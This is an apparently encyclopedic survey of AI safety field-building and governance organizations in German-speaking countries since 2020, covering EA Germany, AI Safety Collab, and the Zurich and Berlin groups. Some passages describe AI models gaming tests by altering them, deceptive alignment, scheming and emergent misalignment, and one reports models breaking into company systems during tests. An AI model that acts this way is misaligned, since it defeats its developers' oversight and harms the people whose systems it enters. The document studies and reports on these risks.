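# AI safety and governance organizations in the German-speaking countries since 2020

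## Which organizations are these, and what existed before them?

Since about 2020, a small number of organizations in Germany, Switzerland and Austria have begun working on the risk that advanced artificial intelligence could cause catastrophic harm. Some recruit and teach students, some do technical research at universities, and a few advise ministries and members of parliament. Much of the available information about them comes from their own websites, event pages and fundraising appeals, and public registers cover only part of what they do.

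### Basic terms

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. The British AI Security Institute does AI safety work when it tests a new model before the developer releases it.

Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. *The AI Risk and Safety Landscape*, Koch, Paaßen and Herbert's account of a workshop at Bielefeld University's centre for interdisciplinary research, gives two examples. Some researchers define a zone of safe operation mathematically and try to prove that a system will never leave it. Others use concepts from neuroscience and cognitive science to try to interpret what happens inside a model.

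Catastrophic risk means the possibility of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control, for example from an AI system that hijacks critical infrastructure. The term does not cover a hiring program that discriminates against women, although such a program does real harm.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing good that achieve the most per euro or hour. It counts AI risk among its priorities. EA Munich, which says it began in October 2015, holds discussions on philosophy, economics and psychology and raises money for charities it considers outstanding.

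Field-building means recruiting, teaching and connecting people so that more of them work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, recommended a grant of €53,000 to Effective Altruism Germany for ML4Good, a ten-day bootcamp in 2024 that taught machine learning and alignment to people early in their careers.

The EU's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI (GPAI) model" for a model that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products, such as the models behind ChatGPT. "Narrow" AI does one job. The Berlin think tank KIRA gives driver assistance in cars as an example of narrow AI in its entry in the Lobbyregister, the German parliament's public record of interest groups (*Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). During the 2023 negotiations over the Act, many people said "foundation model" where the Act now says GPAI model.

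### Four kinds of organization

- Movement and student groups introduce newcomers to effective altruism or to AI safety, mostly through talks, courses and discussion evenings; Effective Altruism Germany is the national example.
- City networks connect people who already study or work on the subject in one place, as in Zurich AI Safety's *Paper Reading Group*, which discusses recent technical papers and recommends some experience of machine learning to anyone who wants to join.
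- Academic research groups work inside universities and institutes that also do much else: at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, for example, one researcher is writing a thesis on red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) for misalignment in AI agents.
- Policy think tanks write studies and proposals for governments and parliaments, and KIRA is the example in Berlin.

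People move easily between these kinds of organization. The researcher at the Max Planck Institute also founded the local group AI Safety Saarland. According to his own profile, Manuel Allgaier used to direct Effective Altruism Germany and the movement's 2022 Berlin conference, and now works on the city network aisafety.berlin.

Safe AI Germany (SAIGE), a national field-building and research initiative that started in January 2026, fits the scheme badly. It offers mentored projects to people in cities without a local group and helps set up new groups in Frankfurt, Bonn and Nuremberg. By its own count, it received 69 applications for its first round and accepted 22 people. Its director was covering all its expenses herself when it published those figures.

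### The field around 2020

Germany had plenty of debate about AI in 2020, but most of it was not about the issues these organizations work on. Harhoff, Heumann and colleagues (2018) had already remarked in a think-tank paper, *Eckpunkte einer nationalen Strategie für Künstliche Intelligenz*, that regulatory and ethical questions came first in Germany, while China, France and Japan were announcing large funding programmes.

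Parliament and government both finished long projects on AI that autumn. On 28 October a study commission of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, submitted a report of about 800 pages. The commission's 38 members of parliament and outside experts had argued over it for two years, according to *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* by Röspel (2020), the Social Democrats' spokesman on the subject. The commission's full title included references to social responsibility and to economic, social and ecological potential.

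Five weeks later the cabinet adopted an update of its national AI strategy, in which the German Federal Government (2020) confirmed that it would raise planned spending on AI from three to five billion euros by 2025. It wanted "AI Made in Europe" to be known for responsible AI oriented to the public good. Clear rules would protect citizens' fundamental rights and strengthen their trust, and a separate data strategy would make more data available while complying with data protection law. The update treated safety mainly as product safety, requiring an AI product to be "as safe to use as any other product". The government also worried that firms used too little AI, since only about six per cent of companies in one survey used it. Bitkom (2020), the digital industry association, complained that the update set no clear priorities and no targets for judging its many projects.

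Research capacity lay with large institutes that had other purposes. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), founded in 1988, is a non-profit public-private partnership with sites including Kaiserslautern, Saarbrücken and Bremen (DFKI, 2025). The Fraunhofer Society, Germany's large applied research organization, had its own institutes for information security and data analysis. In Switzerland, ELLIS's *Unit Zurich*, part of a European network of machine learning researchers, was established on 15 September 2020 at the ETH AI Center, which promotes "trustworthy, accessible, and inclusive" AI systems. The term "trustworthy" was common at the time and has remained in use. appliedAI Institute's *Wegweiser KI 2025* (2025) asked the incoming federal government to put the development and use of trustworthy AI at the centre of its policy.

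By 2020, the argument about catastrophic risk from AI had been available in German for five years. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Mannino, Althaus et al., 2015) presented it in a discussion paper for the Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus (Effective Altruism Foundation). Thomas Metzinger, a professor of philosophy at Mainz, was one of the co-authors. Its reasoning is roughly as follows. Many AI experts think it plausible that somebody will build systems far more intelligent than humans within this century. Such systems could in principle have any goals, and humans would endorse only a tiny part of that range. Humans dominate the planet because they are the most intelligent species on it, so a more intelligent system with other goals could threaten their existence. When the possible damage is that large, a low probability is no reason to ignore the risk.

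Much of the argument depends on the last step, which is also where many critics of the field stop agreeing. It implies that a government should take the danger seriously, but not how much it should spend on a risk whose probability nobody can estimate well.

Mannino and colleagues judged that politicians and researchers were badly neglecting AI safety. They called for research funding to analyze and prevent AI risks, and for international collaboration modeled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory, to make an arms race less likely. They rejected a ban on risky AI research, arguing that the work would move to countries with lower standards. They also wanted ethics committees to supervise experiments with brain-like systems that might be able to suffer.

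The Center on Long-Term Risk, which took this concern with suffering furthest, moved its headquarters from Berlin to London. Its *Our plans for 2020* (2019) reports the move, which the organization later dated to late 2019 (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). Local groups like the one in Munich carried on, with AI as one cause among several.

### Catastrophic risk, AI ethics and reliable AI

An ethics group, an industrial research institute and a catastrophic-risk group can all say that they work on safe AI but have different harms in mind. In medicine, for example, an engineer worries about a system that overlooks a tumour on an X-ray. An AI ethicist asks whether the system works worse for some groups of patients, and what happens to their data. A catastrophic-risk researcher may pay little attention to the hospital and ask whether a general-purpose model could provide enough biological knowledge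 to help someone make a new virus.

iRights.Lab's *Centre for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ZVKI)* is a typical project of the ethics and consumer-protection side. It informs the public about AI in matters that affect consumers, and it develops instruments for evaluating and certifying trustworthy systems. The OECD lists its partners as two Fraunhofer institutes and the Free University of Berlin, with support from the federal ministry then responsible for the environment and consumer protection. Ethics and industrial research therefore already share institutions in Germany, and a certificate of trustworthiness serves both. The consumer gets some protection and the manufacturer gets a product that people will buy.

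Catastrophic-risk groups have no such natural customer. Koch and colleagues point out that the harm these groups want to prevent has never happened, so it is hard to estimate and scientists disagree about it considerably. Ethics groups can point to people whom an algorithm has treated unfairly, and engineers can count failures per thousand trials, but catastrophic-risk groups have only scenarios, arguments and tests of what present models can do.

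Koch and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to different fears about capability. Some researchers fear that people overestimate AI. They look for over-reliance, such as an employer replacing staff with a system that cannot do the job. Others fear that people underestimate AI and that nobody will be ready when a capable system does great damage. According to the workshop, scientists do not even agree on what today's systems can do. If this is right, better measurement should narrow the disagreement, though it would not settle how much weight to give to a disaster without precedent.

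The methods overlap heavily. A technique that explains why a model gave an answer is useful to a hospital, a regulator looking for discrimination and a researcher looking for hidden aims. The same limits also apply to all of them. Some workshop participants warned that a formal safety specification can always miss a rare case, such as a hack, and leave some risk.

Many of the scenarios also overlap, because they depend on people as much as on machines. Discrimination becomes a danger when an institution lets software decide about jobs or schooling. Koch and colleagues describe a case that also involves both, in which a lonely person becomes dependent on an AI companion, gradually radicalizes and commits an act of catastrophic violence.

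The German word *Sicherheit* adds a difficulty because it means both safety and security. AISI Deutschland, the new national institute, has to divide these meanings between two agencies. According to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*, the Federal Network Agency handles "safety", meaning unintended errors, such as a self-driving car noticing an obstacle too late. The Federal Office for Information Security handles "security", the protection of AI systems and their data against attack and misuse. Loss of human control doesn't fit either category very well. The article concedes that the line is not always clear. The break-ins it mentions, in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI entered real companies' computer systems during tests without anyone having planned it, were both unintended errors and attacks.

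There is less agreement on policy than there appears to be. Koch and colleagues end with what they call emerging agreement that, from either point of view, further massive scaling of AI models appears inadvisable, and smaller models for special purposes may be the better way for now. But this is three authors' account of one workshop, and it may not represent the whole field. KIRA, for example, has sent the federal government proposals for expanding Germany's AI computing capacity. Such proposals are compatible with opposing a race to ever larger models, but KIRA's priorities clearly differ from those in the Bielefeld summary.

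### Chronology, 2020 to 2026

- 2 December 2020: The German cabinet adopts its updated AI strategy.
- 2022: The effective altruism movement holds its EAGxBerlin conference.
- November 2023: Germany, France and Italy stall the AI Act negotiations over foundation models, as Visser (2023) reported in *AI Act*.
- 2 January 2024: KIRA makes its first entry in the Lobbyregister.
- July 2025: The EU's Code of Practice for providers of GPAI models appears.
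- Autumn 2025: BlueDot Impact's *Zurich AI Safety Day* draws over 200 people, by the organizers' count in *Swiss AI Safety Days 2026* (2026).
- 4 March 2026: SAIGE presents itself online at BlueDot Impact's *Launch* (2026).
- 8 June 2026: Germany formally decides to create a national institute, according to Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*.
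- 31 August 2026: AISI Deutschland starts work in Berlin.
- 7–8 November 2026: Date set for the Swiss AI Safety Days at ETH Zurich, where the organizers expect more than 300 participants.

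## How has Effective Altruism Germany brought people into AI safety?

Effective Altruism Germany (EA Germany) is the umbrella organization of the country's effective altruism movement. AI safety is one of several causes that people may take up after attending its conference or career programme. EA Germany planned to test its own AI safety programmes in 2024 but started none of them. Germans who wanted an introductory course around that time could take AI Safety Collab, run by other people.

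### Staff, budget and funders

EA Germany is a registered non-profit with more than 100 members and a six-member board. It probably grew out of the Netzwerk für Effektiven Altruismus Deutschland (NEAD), a registered association. Effective altruists founded the association at a retreat in Cologne on 5 October 2019, according to NEAD's *Announcing the launch of the German Effective Altruism Network*.

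Volunteers ran EA Germany at first. In its report for 2023, it put its new staff at five people, or 4 full-time equivalents (FTE, where two half-time employees count as one). A year later it was down to four people and 2.7 FTE. It attributed the drop to a shortage of money, too few candidates for communications work, and a lack of high-impact opportunities for its general activities. EA Germany said its core activities would cost around €360,000 in 2024, a figure that excludes the Berlin conference and the money it handles for other people.

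Most of Effective Altruism Germany's money comes from inside the movement. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the movement's international organization, pays part of the running costs and funds the conference. Open Philanthropy also contributes through the German donation charity Effektiv Spenden, but this grant comes from Open Philanthropy's global health and wellbeing programme, not its AI spending.

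CEA cut its grant to EA Germany for 2024 by 40 per cent. Private donors covered the shortfall with about €96,000, of which €59,000 had already come in when EA Germany appealed for the remaining €37,000. By the end of 2024, EA Germany was again waiting for CEA's decision. A cut could leave it up to €74,000 short, and it did not have the reserves to continue past February 2025 if the grant was not renewed.

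### The conference, the local groups and the payroll service

EA Germany has organized EAGxBerlin, its largest event, since 2022, and about 500 people took part in 2024. EAGx conferences are effective altruism's regional meetings, where people hear talks and arrange one-to-one conversations with others who already work on a cause. One participant in 2024 said they had planned to stay in software development but decided at the conference to try technical AI safety research. EA Germany quoted the comment in a fundraising post and did not report how many other participants made a similar decision.

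EA Germany's smaller programmes lead people to various causes, not only AI safety. In the summer of 2024, 22 of 40 to 45 applicants completed the introduction to effective altruism, and 23 of about 50 completed the career planning programme. One participant in the career programme concluded that he should stay in consultancy and donate to neglected animal welfare projects. This is a success by EA Germany's standards, although it doesn't contribute to AI safety.

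EA Germany counted 29 active local groups in 2024, with 5 to 50 active members each. It held two retreats a year for their organizers, ran a monthly call, and spoke to each team about twice a year. In its April 2025 strategy, it handed most of this support to CEA (EA Germany, 2025). Only 16 people had come to the last organizers' retreat, and attendance at the monthly calls had dropped from about 15 to fewer than 10. Groups with a concrete problem usually solved it in one conversation, and the other groups got little out of the calls.

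EA Germany's clearest direct help for AI safety is administrative. A researcher in Germany who wins a grant from a foreign foundation has to sort out taxes and health insurance, so EA Germany offers to become the formal employer ("employer of record"). It keeps 6 per cent of the grant to cover its costs. Fabian Schimpf, who left his job to research alignment on a grant from the Long Term Future Fund, estimated that the service saved him a month of work. In 2024 EA Germany employed 12 grant-holders, including Max Räuker, who had a field-building project in AI governance.

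EA Germany also receives and holds money for projects that have no legal form of their own. ML4Good Germany was one of nine such projects and groups in 2024, which probably explains why Open Philanthropy made its bootcamp grant to EA Germany. EA Germany is unsure how valuable these services are, because it has not worked out what the grant-holders would have done without them. A commercial payroll company might have served some of them just as well.

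### The AI safety programmes planned for 2024

At the end of 2023, EA Germany wanted to do much more to bring people into AI safety. It wrote that many members of the German movement already worked in the field or were taking related PhDs, though it gave no number, and that nobody was guiding potential newcomers. It reasoned that if AI that transforms society is only a few years away, the most useful recruits are experienced professionals who can start now. If there is more time, it makes sense to keep teaching students how to choose between causes. EA Germany found both scenarios credible enough to spend some effort on each approach.

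It planned four programmes:

- Outreach to information security experts, machine learning PhD students and senior employees of companies, whom AI safety organizations might hire directly.
- A German-language website and newsletter on AI safety, with translations of well-known English texts.
- An "AI Safety Fundamentals" course near important universities, with volunteers leading the discussions.
- Events and retreats on global catastrophic risks.

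Effective Altruism Germany planned not to rely on the effective altruism name for this work, because it regarded AI safety as a separate field. Unusually among these organizations, it also set targets in advance. At least 15 people had to complete the course and rate their likelihood of recommending it above eight, and the course could cost no more than the introduction to effective altruism. The target for the website was to draw in five promising people.

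A year later, EA Germany reported that it had not found "a good fit" for these plans and had started none of them. It didn't explain why it hadn't found one, but it admitted that it had tried too many things in 2024 with less staff time than expected. It offered its notes to anyone who wanted to take up one of the ideas.

EA Germany does not say what share of its time or money goes to AI. None of the ten programmes in its strategy for 2025 is specifically about AI. The programmes include the conference, career planning, a yearly retreat and a weekend seminar for holders of scholarships for gifted students. EA Germany also decided to advertise the whole range of causes more strongly, because fewer people were applying to its programmes. AI safety presumably benefits from some of this, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

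Niels Doehring, a former neuroscientist who organized EAGxBerlin 2025, has since become EA Germany's director and recently moved to Berlin. He and Milli wrote in an invitation to an evening presentation of his plans that the new focus would include more in-person events in Berlin. Such events address a weakness that EA Germany described in its 2025 strategy: a national organization rarely meets its members face to face, so trust forms more slowly than in a local group. The invitation does not mention AI. Berlin already has a city network for AI safety, so more events there could bring its members together with EA Germany's, but they would do less for people in Aachen or Munich.

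### How AI Safety Collab works

AI Safety Collab is a free introductory course on AI safety for students and professionals. Small groups read the same texts and discuss them every week, mostly online. The version that ran from August to October 2025 had four steps, which ENAIS's *AI Safety Collab 2025 Summer Local Organizer Sign-ups Open* sets out for groups that want to join.

1. A participant applies through a form and chooses a track. The technical track used the AI Safety Atlas, an online textbook, and the governance track used material from BlueDot Impact. Volunteers who want to lead a group apply separately.
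2. Each week for eight weeks the participant works through the assigned reading. People in the earlier German rounds reported spending a little over two hours a week on it.
3. The participant then joins a weekly discussion with a facilitator. The groups have five to ten members, and some meet in person where enough people live in the same city.
4. After the eight weeks, anyone who wants to can spend four more weeks on a project.

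A central team handles applications, sets timetables and trains facilitators. Local groups advertise the course, supply facilitators if they can, and afterwards talk individually with the most interested participants. This works well for small university groups, which get a ready-made course for a few hours' work a week and keep the contacts.

Announcements since 2025 describe AI Safety Collab as a project of ENAIS, the European Network for AI Safety, and EA Germany does not run it. The earlier German rounds were called AIS Collab Germany, and their organizers at that time considered ENAIS a possible partner or funder. The coordinator was Evander Hammer, whose affiliation is listed as "Independent" in 1E9's speaker profile *Evander Hammer*.

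Hammer's course is easy to confuse with the one EA Germany was planning. In its 2024 festival programme, 1E9, a German think tank and event organizer, called Hammer's course the "AI Safety Fundamentals course in Germany", almost the same name EA Germany had given its own. The two also drew on some of the same people. The organizers of AIS Collab Germany recommended advertising more widely outside effective altruism networks, so many of the early participants presumably came from those networks. EA Germany may have helped in small ways, but its report for 2024 does not mention Hammer's course by name.

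### From application to completion

AIS Collab Germany published figures for two rounds, including unfavorable ones. This reporting is more candid than most of what these organizations publish.

| | Winter 2023 | Summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 118 | 83 |
| Attended at least one session | 63 | 60 |
| Completed the course | 30 | 38 |
| Projects submitted | Fewer than 5 | 2 |
| Answered the feedback survey | About 18 | About 8 |

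In the winter round, the organizers confirmed more than 95 per cent of the applicants, but 55 of the 118 never came to a session. About half of those who came completed the course, so a quarter of the applicants finished. The summer round drew fewer applications, but a larger share of applicants turned up, and 46 per cent finished.

Participants could complete the course without attending to the end. Weekly attendance fell from about 90 to 40 per cent in the winter round. In the summer round it started at 78 per cent, fell to 38 and recovered to 48. If these are percentages of the 60 active participants, about 29 people were still attending at the end of the summer round, yet the organizers counted 38 completions. They do not say what completion required, and they recommended stricter requirements for the certificate.

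Across both rounds, the 123 people who attended at least once submitted at most six projects. This matters because a project is the only part of the course that shows whether participants can apply what they have read. Someone who has discussed articles for eight weeks knows the vocabulary, but an employer in this field would want to see a small experiment or a policy memo. The organizers proposed making projects and exercises compulsory, offering small prizes, and adding a final quiz.

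The organizers estimated that they and the moderators spent 9 to 10 hours per graduate, or 600 to 700 hours for the 68 people who completed the course. They considered this similar to other introductory programmes. Whether it was a good use of volunteers' time depends on what the graduates did afterwards.

EA Germany's targets for its own abandoned course provide a rough comparison. Both rounds easily passed the minimum of 15 completions but missed the target recommendation score of more than eight, averaging about 7.8 in the winter and 7 in the summer.

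### Careers and other claims of impact

The organizers state that around a quarter of participants reported a long-term interest in an AI safety career. This figure comes from the feedback survey, which about 18 people answered in one round and about 8 in the other. A quarter of those respondents is six or seven people.

Those who answered were probably not typical either. The main survey came at the end of the course, when more than half of the active participants had stopped attending regularly, and people who had lost interest in a free online course had little reason to fill in its questionnaire. Some people who didn't answer may have wanted such a career too, but the survey doesn't show that the course turned a quarter of its 123 active participants, or about 30 people, into future AI safety researchers.

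The survey also cannot show how many people carried out their plans. In the winter round, the organizers counted plans for an internship or a thesis as well as long-term career changes. In the summer round, they wrote only that people planned to "explore" careers related to AI safety. A thesis can be a first step into research, and some people who enter the field presumably start with such a plan.

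About half of the winter respondents and about a quarter of the summer respondents said they would not have engaged with AI safety without the course. This question matters because the course adds little if all its participants would have found BlueDot Impact's material anyway. But the fall from a half to a quarter means almost nothing with eight respondents, since one changed answer would move the result by more than 12 percentage points. People are also bad at guessing what they would have done otherwise.

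The organizers knew most of this. They asked readers to treat the results as "indicative rather than definitive" and recommended a follow-up survey three months after the course. With little effort, such a survey could establish whether each of the 68 graduates had since applied for a job, begun a thesis or joined another programme. The later announcements of AI Safety Collab contain no results from a follow-up survey.

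The advertising was less careful. In January 2025, Evander H. and gergo (2025) advertised the course in *AI Safety Collab 2025* by citing 63 per cent completion, a satisfaction score of 8.9 out of 10 and "strong career transition outcomes". The completion rate matches only the summer 2024 round, and it counts only people who attended at least once. In the German figures, 8.9 appears only as the winter round's score for community feeling. The average score for recommending the course to a peer was at least a point lower. Participants seem to have liked each other more than the course, and the advertisement should have distinguished between the two.

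### The international course after 2024

In 2025 the course became much larger and stopped being mainly German. For the spring round, AIS Collab Germany counted 372 applicants, accepted 312 and placed 236 in groups. Applications were about four and a half times as high as in summer 2024, and acceptances a little less than four times as high, though the organization described the growth as roughly fivefold.

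The organizers also reported that a larger share of accepted applicants had become active, 76 per cent in 2025 against 73 per cent in 2024. The two figures are not comparable, because in 2024 a person counted as active after attending at least one session, while in 2025 a place in a group was enough, even for someone who never attended. The organizers left the 2025 entries for attendance, completions and projects blank, to be filled in when the round was over.

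Berlin had 12 participants, about 5 per cent of the 234 whose locations the organizers counted, compared with 32 in London, 15 in Paris, 10 in Moscow and 9 in Bengaluru. The published list gives cities for about half of the participants, so others may have been in Munich, Aachen or Heidelberg. No other German city can have had more than nine, because Berlin is the only one among the five largest locations. Most of the course's growth was outside Germany, and the figures do not show whether more people in Germany took it than the year before.

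A larger international course may still be good for German participants, because people in towns with no local group can join online discussions and a central team can produce better materials than a few volunteers in one country. But the German organizers had wanted to add readings on German and EU governance, and a curriculum shared with participants in London and Bengaluru leaves little room for them, so a newcomer might learn the standard arguments about loss of control but not which German ministry deals with AI.

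The summer round of 2025 kept the eight-week format. The winter round, from 26 January to 1 March 2026, had only an orientation week and four weeks of discussion. *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter* (Lili and Dennis, 2025) advertised it with a completion rate of 54 per cent in recent cohorts and an average satisfaction of 9.5 out of 10. It also referred to strong early-career moves towards AI safety work, again without a number. ENAIS said it lacked the funds to pay facilitators, and a shorter course is easier to staff with volunteers. It is also easier to finish, so its completion rates will not be comparable with those of the eight-week course.

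By the summer of 2026 AI Safety Collab was also offering the Better Futures Fellowship, a nine-week programme about how to make the future go well if humanity survives. Its core reading is research by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleagues, and several weeks deal with advanced AI, including who would control it. Every participant has to publish a piece of work during the last four weeks, which fixes the most obvious weakness of the German rounds. According to ENAIS's *Applications Open*, the programme runs from 31 August to 1 November 2026, and applicants should already have relevant background.

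The fellowship's organizers claim 2,361 applicants and more than 1,000 participants over 11 rounds of AI safety courses. If these totals include the two German rounds, those rounds drew fewer than one in ten of the applicants. The organizers give no German breakdown for the rest.

A course made for Germany may return. SAIGE, whose founder previously worked with AI Safety Collab according to Foresight Institute's *Jessica Pu Wang*, has considered working with AI Safety Collab to offer an introductory course adapted to Germany. SAIGE listed this as a possible second-phase project if it found funding, not as a current priority.

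## What do the university and city groups do?

The university and city groups usually meet in person, while AI Safety Collab teaches mostly online. The groups run reading groups, talks, shared working days and, in Zurich, a conference. Volunteers do most of the work. The groups' event announcements are good evidence of what they offer but weaker evidence of attendance.

### A reading-group evening

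The most detailed programme comes from Lausanne, in French-speaking Switzerland. In the spring of 2026, a reading group called *AI Safety Fellowship* met there on four Thursdays from 18:30 to 20:00. It was meant for students of the technical university EPFL and the neighbouring University of Lausanne, mostly with a technical background, but anyone could come. Participants needed no knowledge of AI safety, but they had to know the basics of machine learning, such as how a reward function steers training. The organizers asked people to sign up only if they could attend at least three sessions.

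Nobody had to prepare. The group read for 40 minutes on the spot, mainly from the AI Safety Atlas, the online textbook that AI Safety Collab also used. That left up to 50 minutes for a structured discussion, and the organizers provided dinner. The four evenings covered the standard reasons for thinking that advanced AI may be hard to control:

1. Alignment differs from debugging. A programmer can look for the faulty line in ordinary software, but nobody wrote the rules inside a trained model line by line.
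2. A system can meet the letter of its goal and miss the point ("specification gaming"), like a program that passes a test by altering the test. Training on human ratings has a similar limit, because people may prefer an answer that only sounds right.
3. Training can produce a system with a goal of its own that differs from the intended one. Such a system might behave well only while it is in training ("deceptive alignment").
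4. People may one day have to check the work of systems that are better at it than they are. Researchers are looking for ways to do this ("scalable oversight"), and some study whether a weak model can usefully supervise a stronger one.

Reading during the session is a sensible solution to a common problem in discussion groups, where many participants haven't done the reading. It also keeps the course very short. Participants read for 40 minutes in each of four sessions, or 2 hours and 40 minutes in total, which is not much more than participants in the German rounds of AI Safety Collab read in a single week. The third session alone covers ideas that researchers have argued about for years. A student who attends all four will know what the main problems are but will need much more preparation before working on any of them.

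Zurich AI Safety recommends its paper reading group to people who have completed its introductory course or a similar one. At one meeting, Alex Lloyd presented a paper on "anti-scheming" that Lloyd had written with others at Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception. Scheming here means that a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Participants could question Lloyd about the research. The organizers recommended reading at least some of the paper beforehand but did not require it.

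The event pages list "16 Went" for the Lausanne course and "23 Went" for the Zurich meeting. These figures probably count registrations. Both groups, like most others in this section, use the booking site Luma. Luma's *Managing Your Guest List* explains that "Going" means guests whom the host has approved, and that hosts get a separate count of guests who have checked in. The page for BlueDot Impact's *AI Futures Forum* in Berlin showed 37 people "Going" at one point before the event, and BlueDot Impact's page showed 76 "Went" afterwards. The label apparently changes after the event, while the number still counts approved sign-ups. Some people who register for free events don't attend, so actual attendance was probably lower.

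### Zurich

Newcomers to Zurich AI Safety can attend an introductory event, take a course, and then join a paper group. At one such event, the undated *AI Safety Intro Evening* at ETH Zurich, the city's technical university, a group of students spent an hour and a half explaining current problems with artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's), what researchers were doing about them, and how worried one should be. They also presented the six-week course, AGI Safety Fundamentals. The evening had 53 sign-ups, more than twice as many as the paper group's meeting, but the announcements do not show how many people went through all three steps.

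The group's largest event so far was the Zurich AI Safety Day on 27 September 2025, which it organized with BlueDot Impact, a provider of AI safety courses. Open Philanthropy paid for it. According to the organizers' report, *Learnings from the Zurich AI Safety Day*, more than 350 people applied and more than 200 took part. The ten-hour event offered 14 talks and workshops, and more than 20 organizations had stands, including the British AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. The organizers wanted about 40 per cent of the participants to be new to the field, and by their count 36.5 per cent were.

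The organizers advertised the conference as an AI safety event rather than an effective altruism one because they thought this would attract more people who already work with AI. Zurich has many such people, at ETH and at companies such as Google DeepMind. EA Germany had come to the same conclusion about the label when it planned its own AI safety programmes.

Participants gave the day an average rating of 4.63 out of 5. The organizers also report that 80 per cent of attendees decided on concrete next steps, and that 74 per cent considered the conference at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. But only 85 people, about a third of those present, answered the survey, so 80 per cent means 68 people. A next step can be anything from sending an email to changing jobs, and few people can accurately judge how much more valuable a conference was than whatever else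 they would have done that Saturday.

*Swiss AI Safety Days 2026*, the invitation to this year's event, states that 80 per cent of participants left with next steps "for their AI Safety careers". The earlier report gave that figure without mentioning careers or AI safety. The invitation also mentions that the 2025 conference was named the best event of the Swiss AI Weeks. A local performance art group chose it from more than 230 events.

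The survey is more useful for showing what people valued. Two thirds of respondents picked one-to-one conversations among the most meaningful parts of the day, 58 per cent picked informal contacts, and half picked the organizations' stands. One participant had talked to possible PhD supervisors. A reading group of 20 students cannot provide such contacts, and they are a good reason to hold a conference even if the talks are available online.

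The organizers reported several problems with the conference. They had one month to prepare after the grant was confirmed. They set up the networking app too late to introduce all its features, which made it harder for participants to find the right people, and the printed schedule they handed out was already out of date. They invited journalists and politicians, but none came, so the conference reached people who might work in the field but not the Swiss public or its representatives.

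The group kept to its schedule because, as a recognized student organization at ETH, it could arrange rooms before it had any money, mostly for free. A professional organization without that status would have had to hire a venue.

The Swiss AI Safety Days, planned for 7–8 November 2026 at ETH, are supposed to be bigger, with two days instead of one and more than 30 organizations. The organizers are aiming for more than 300 participants and say they have more staff and started planning earlier.

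### Berlin

AI Safety Berlin is a network of people in the city who work in research, policy or field-building. Gergő (2025) shared its launch message in February 2025 in *AIS Berlin, events, opportunities and the flipped gameboard*, a newsletter for organizers of such groups. The founders had no funding and did the work in a personal capacity. They were open to funding but not yet looking for it.

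The network's basic event is an evening meetup, open to newcomers. At AI Safety Berlin's *AI Safety Meetup* in early 2025, doors opened at 19:15, and Markov, a Berlin-based researcher from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, began his talk at 19:45. At 20:30 anyone could make an announcement or propose a topic, and at 20:40 people split into small groups, which usually go on until 22:30 or later. The event had 43 sign-ups.

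The groups discuss the same topics as the field does elsewhere. In *Berlin AI Safety Meetup March 2025*, GuyP (2025) invited people to discuss a new paper on "emergent misalignment", the finding that a model trained on one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, may start to behave badly in unrelated conversations. At AI Safety Berlin's next meetup, held at the offices of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, Markov described three ways AI could cause serious harm. Criminals or hostile states could misuse it, a system could pursue the wrong aims, or people could gradually lose influence over important institutions even though each step looked reasonable at the time.

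AI Safety Berlin also organizes working days, when people share desks, have lunch together and talk about their projects. *AI Safety Lunch + Coworking @ Techspace* had 15 sign-ups, and *AI Safety Lunch + Coworking @ Machwerk*, where the network paid for the desks, had 22. In 2026 the working days moved to a building in the east of the city. The network rents desks there next to the Berlin office of the Foresight Institute, an American non-profit, according to *AI Safety Lunch + Coworking @ CIC*. A day in May with a speaker from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, had 32 sign-ups before it took place, according to *AI Safety Lunch, Coworking & Talk with Ben from ControlAI*.

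These days probably matter most to researchers on individual grants, who have no office and no colleagues in the city. A network that started without funding now pays rent to host them, so it must have found donors or regular users who contribute, but it is unclear from its announcements which.

AI Safety Berlin has held its larger events with partners. The AI Futures Forum, held with BlueDot Impact in 2025, ran from 11:00 to about 18:00 and began with talks of one to three minutes each. Small groups then discussed technical research, policy or field-building, and in the afternoon the participants set their own programme. In the summer of 2026, AI Safety Berlin held *Getting European AI Right* with the Hertie AI Policy Initiative, a student-led group at the Hertie School, a public policy university. The event featured *Europe 2031*, a scenario in which Europe falls behind in AI and becomes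 politically and economically sidelined. Two of its authors answered questions for 45 minutes, and discussions at separate tables followed until 21:30. The event page shows 206 sign-ups, and the organizers had planned for about 200 people.

That is almost five times as many as at the meetup in early 2025, but the network has not necessarily grown fivefold. The scenario had just been in the *Guardian*, the *Economist* and *Die Zeit*, and may have drawn people who worry about Europe's economic decline but have no interest in whether AI systems escape human control. A policy school in central Berlin is also likely to attract such people.

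A much smaller event gives a better idea of how many specialists there are. For an invitation-only meeting in 2025, Allgaier and Hecker, in *AI Governance Berlin*, counted at least 10 people in the city who worked professionally on AI governance, and more than 30 others who had relevant policy experience and understood the subject well. They invited only people who had spent over 50 hours studying or working in the field, hoped for 12 to 20, and got 11 sign-ups. They counted only people they knew of, so they will have missed some, particularly civil servants who never go to meetups. Even if they missed half of the professionals, Berlin had perhaps 20 specialists on the policy side.

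### Saarbrücken, Aachen, Tübingen and Munich

AI Safety Saarland is the most visible of the smaller groups. Its founder, Manon Kempermann, is now the technical lead at SAIGE, which says she organized events including a talk with Anthropic that had more than 300 attendees. The group also ran a research incubator, a programme in which mentors guide newcomers through a project of their own.

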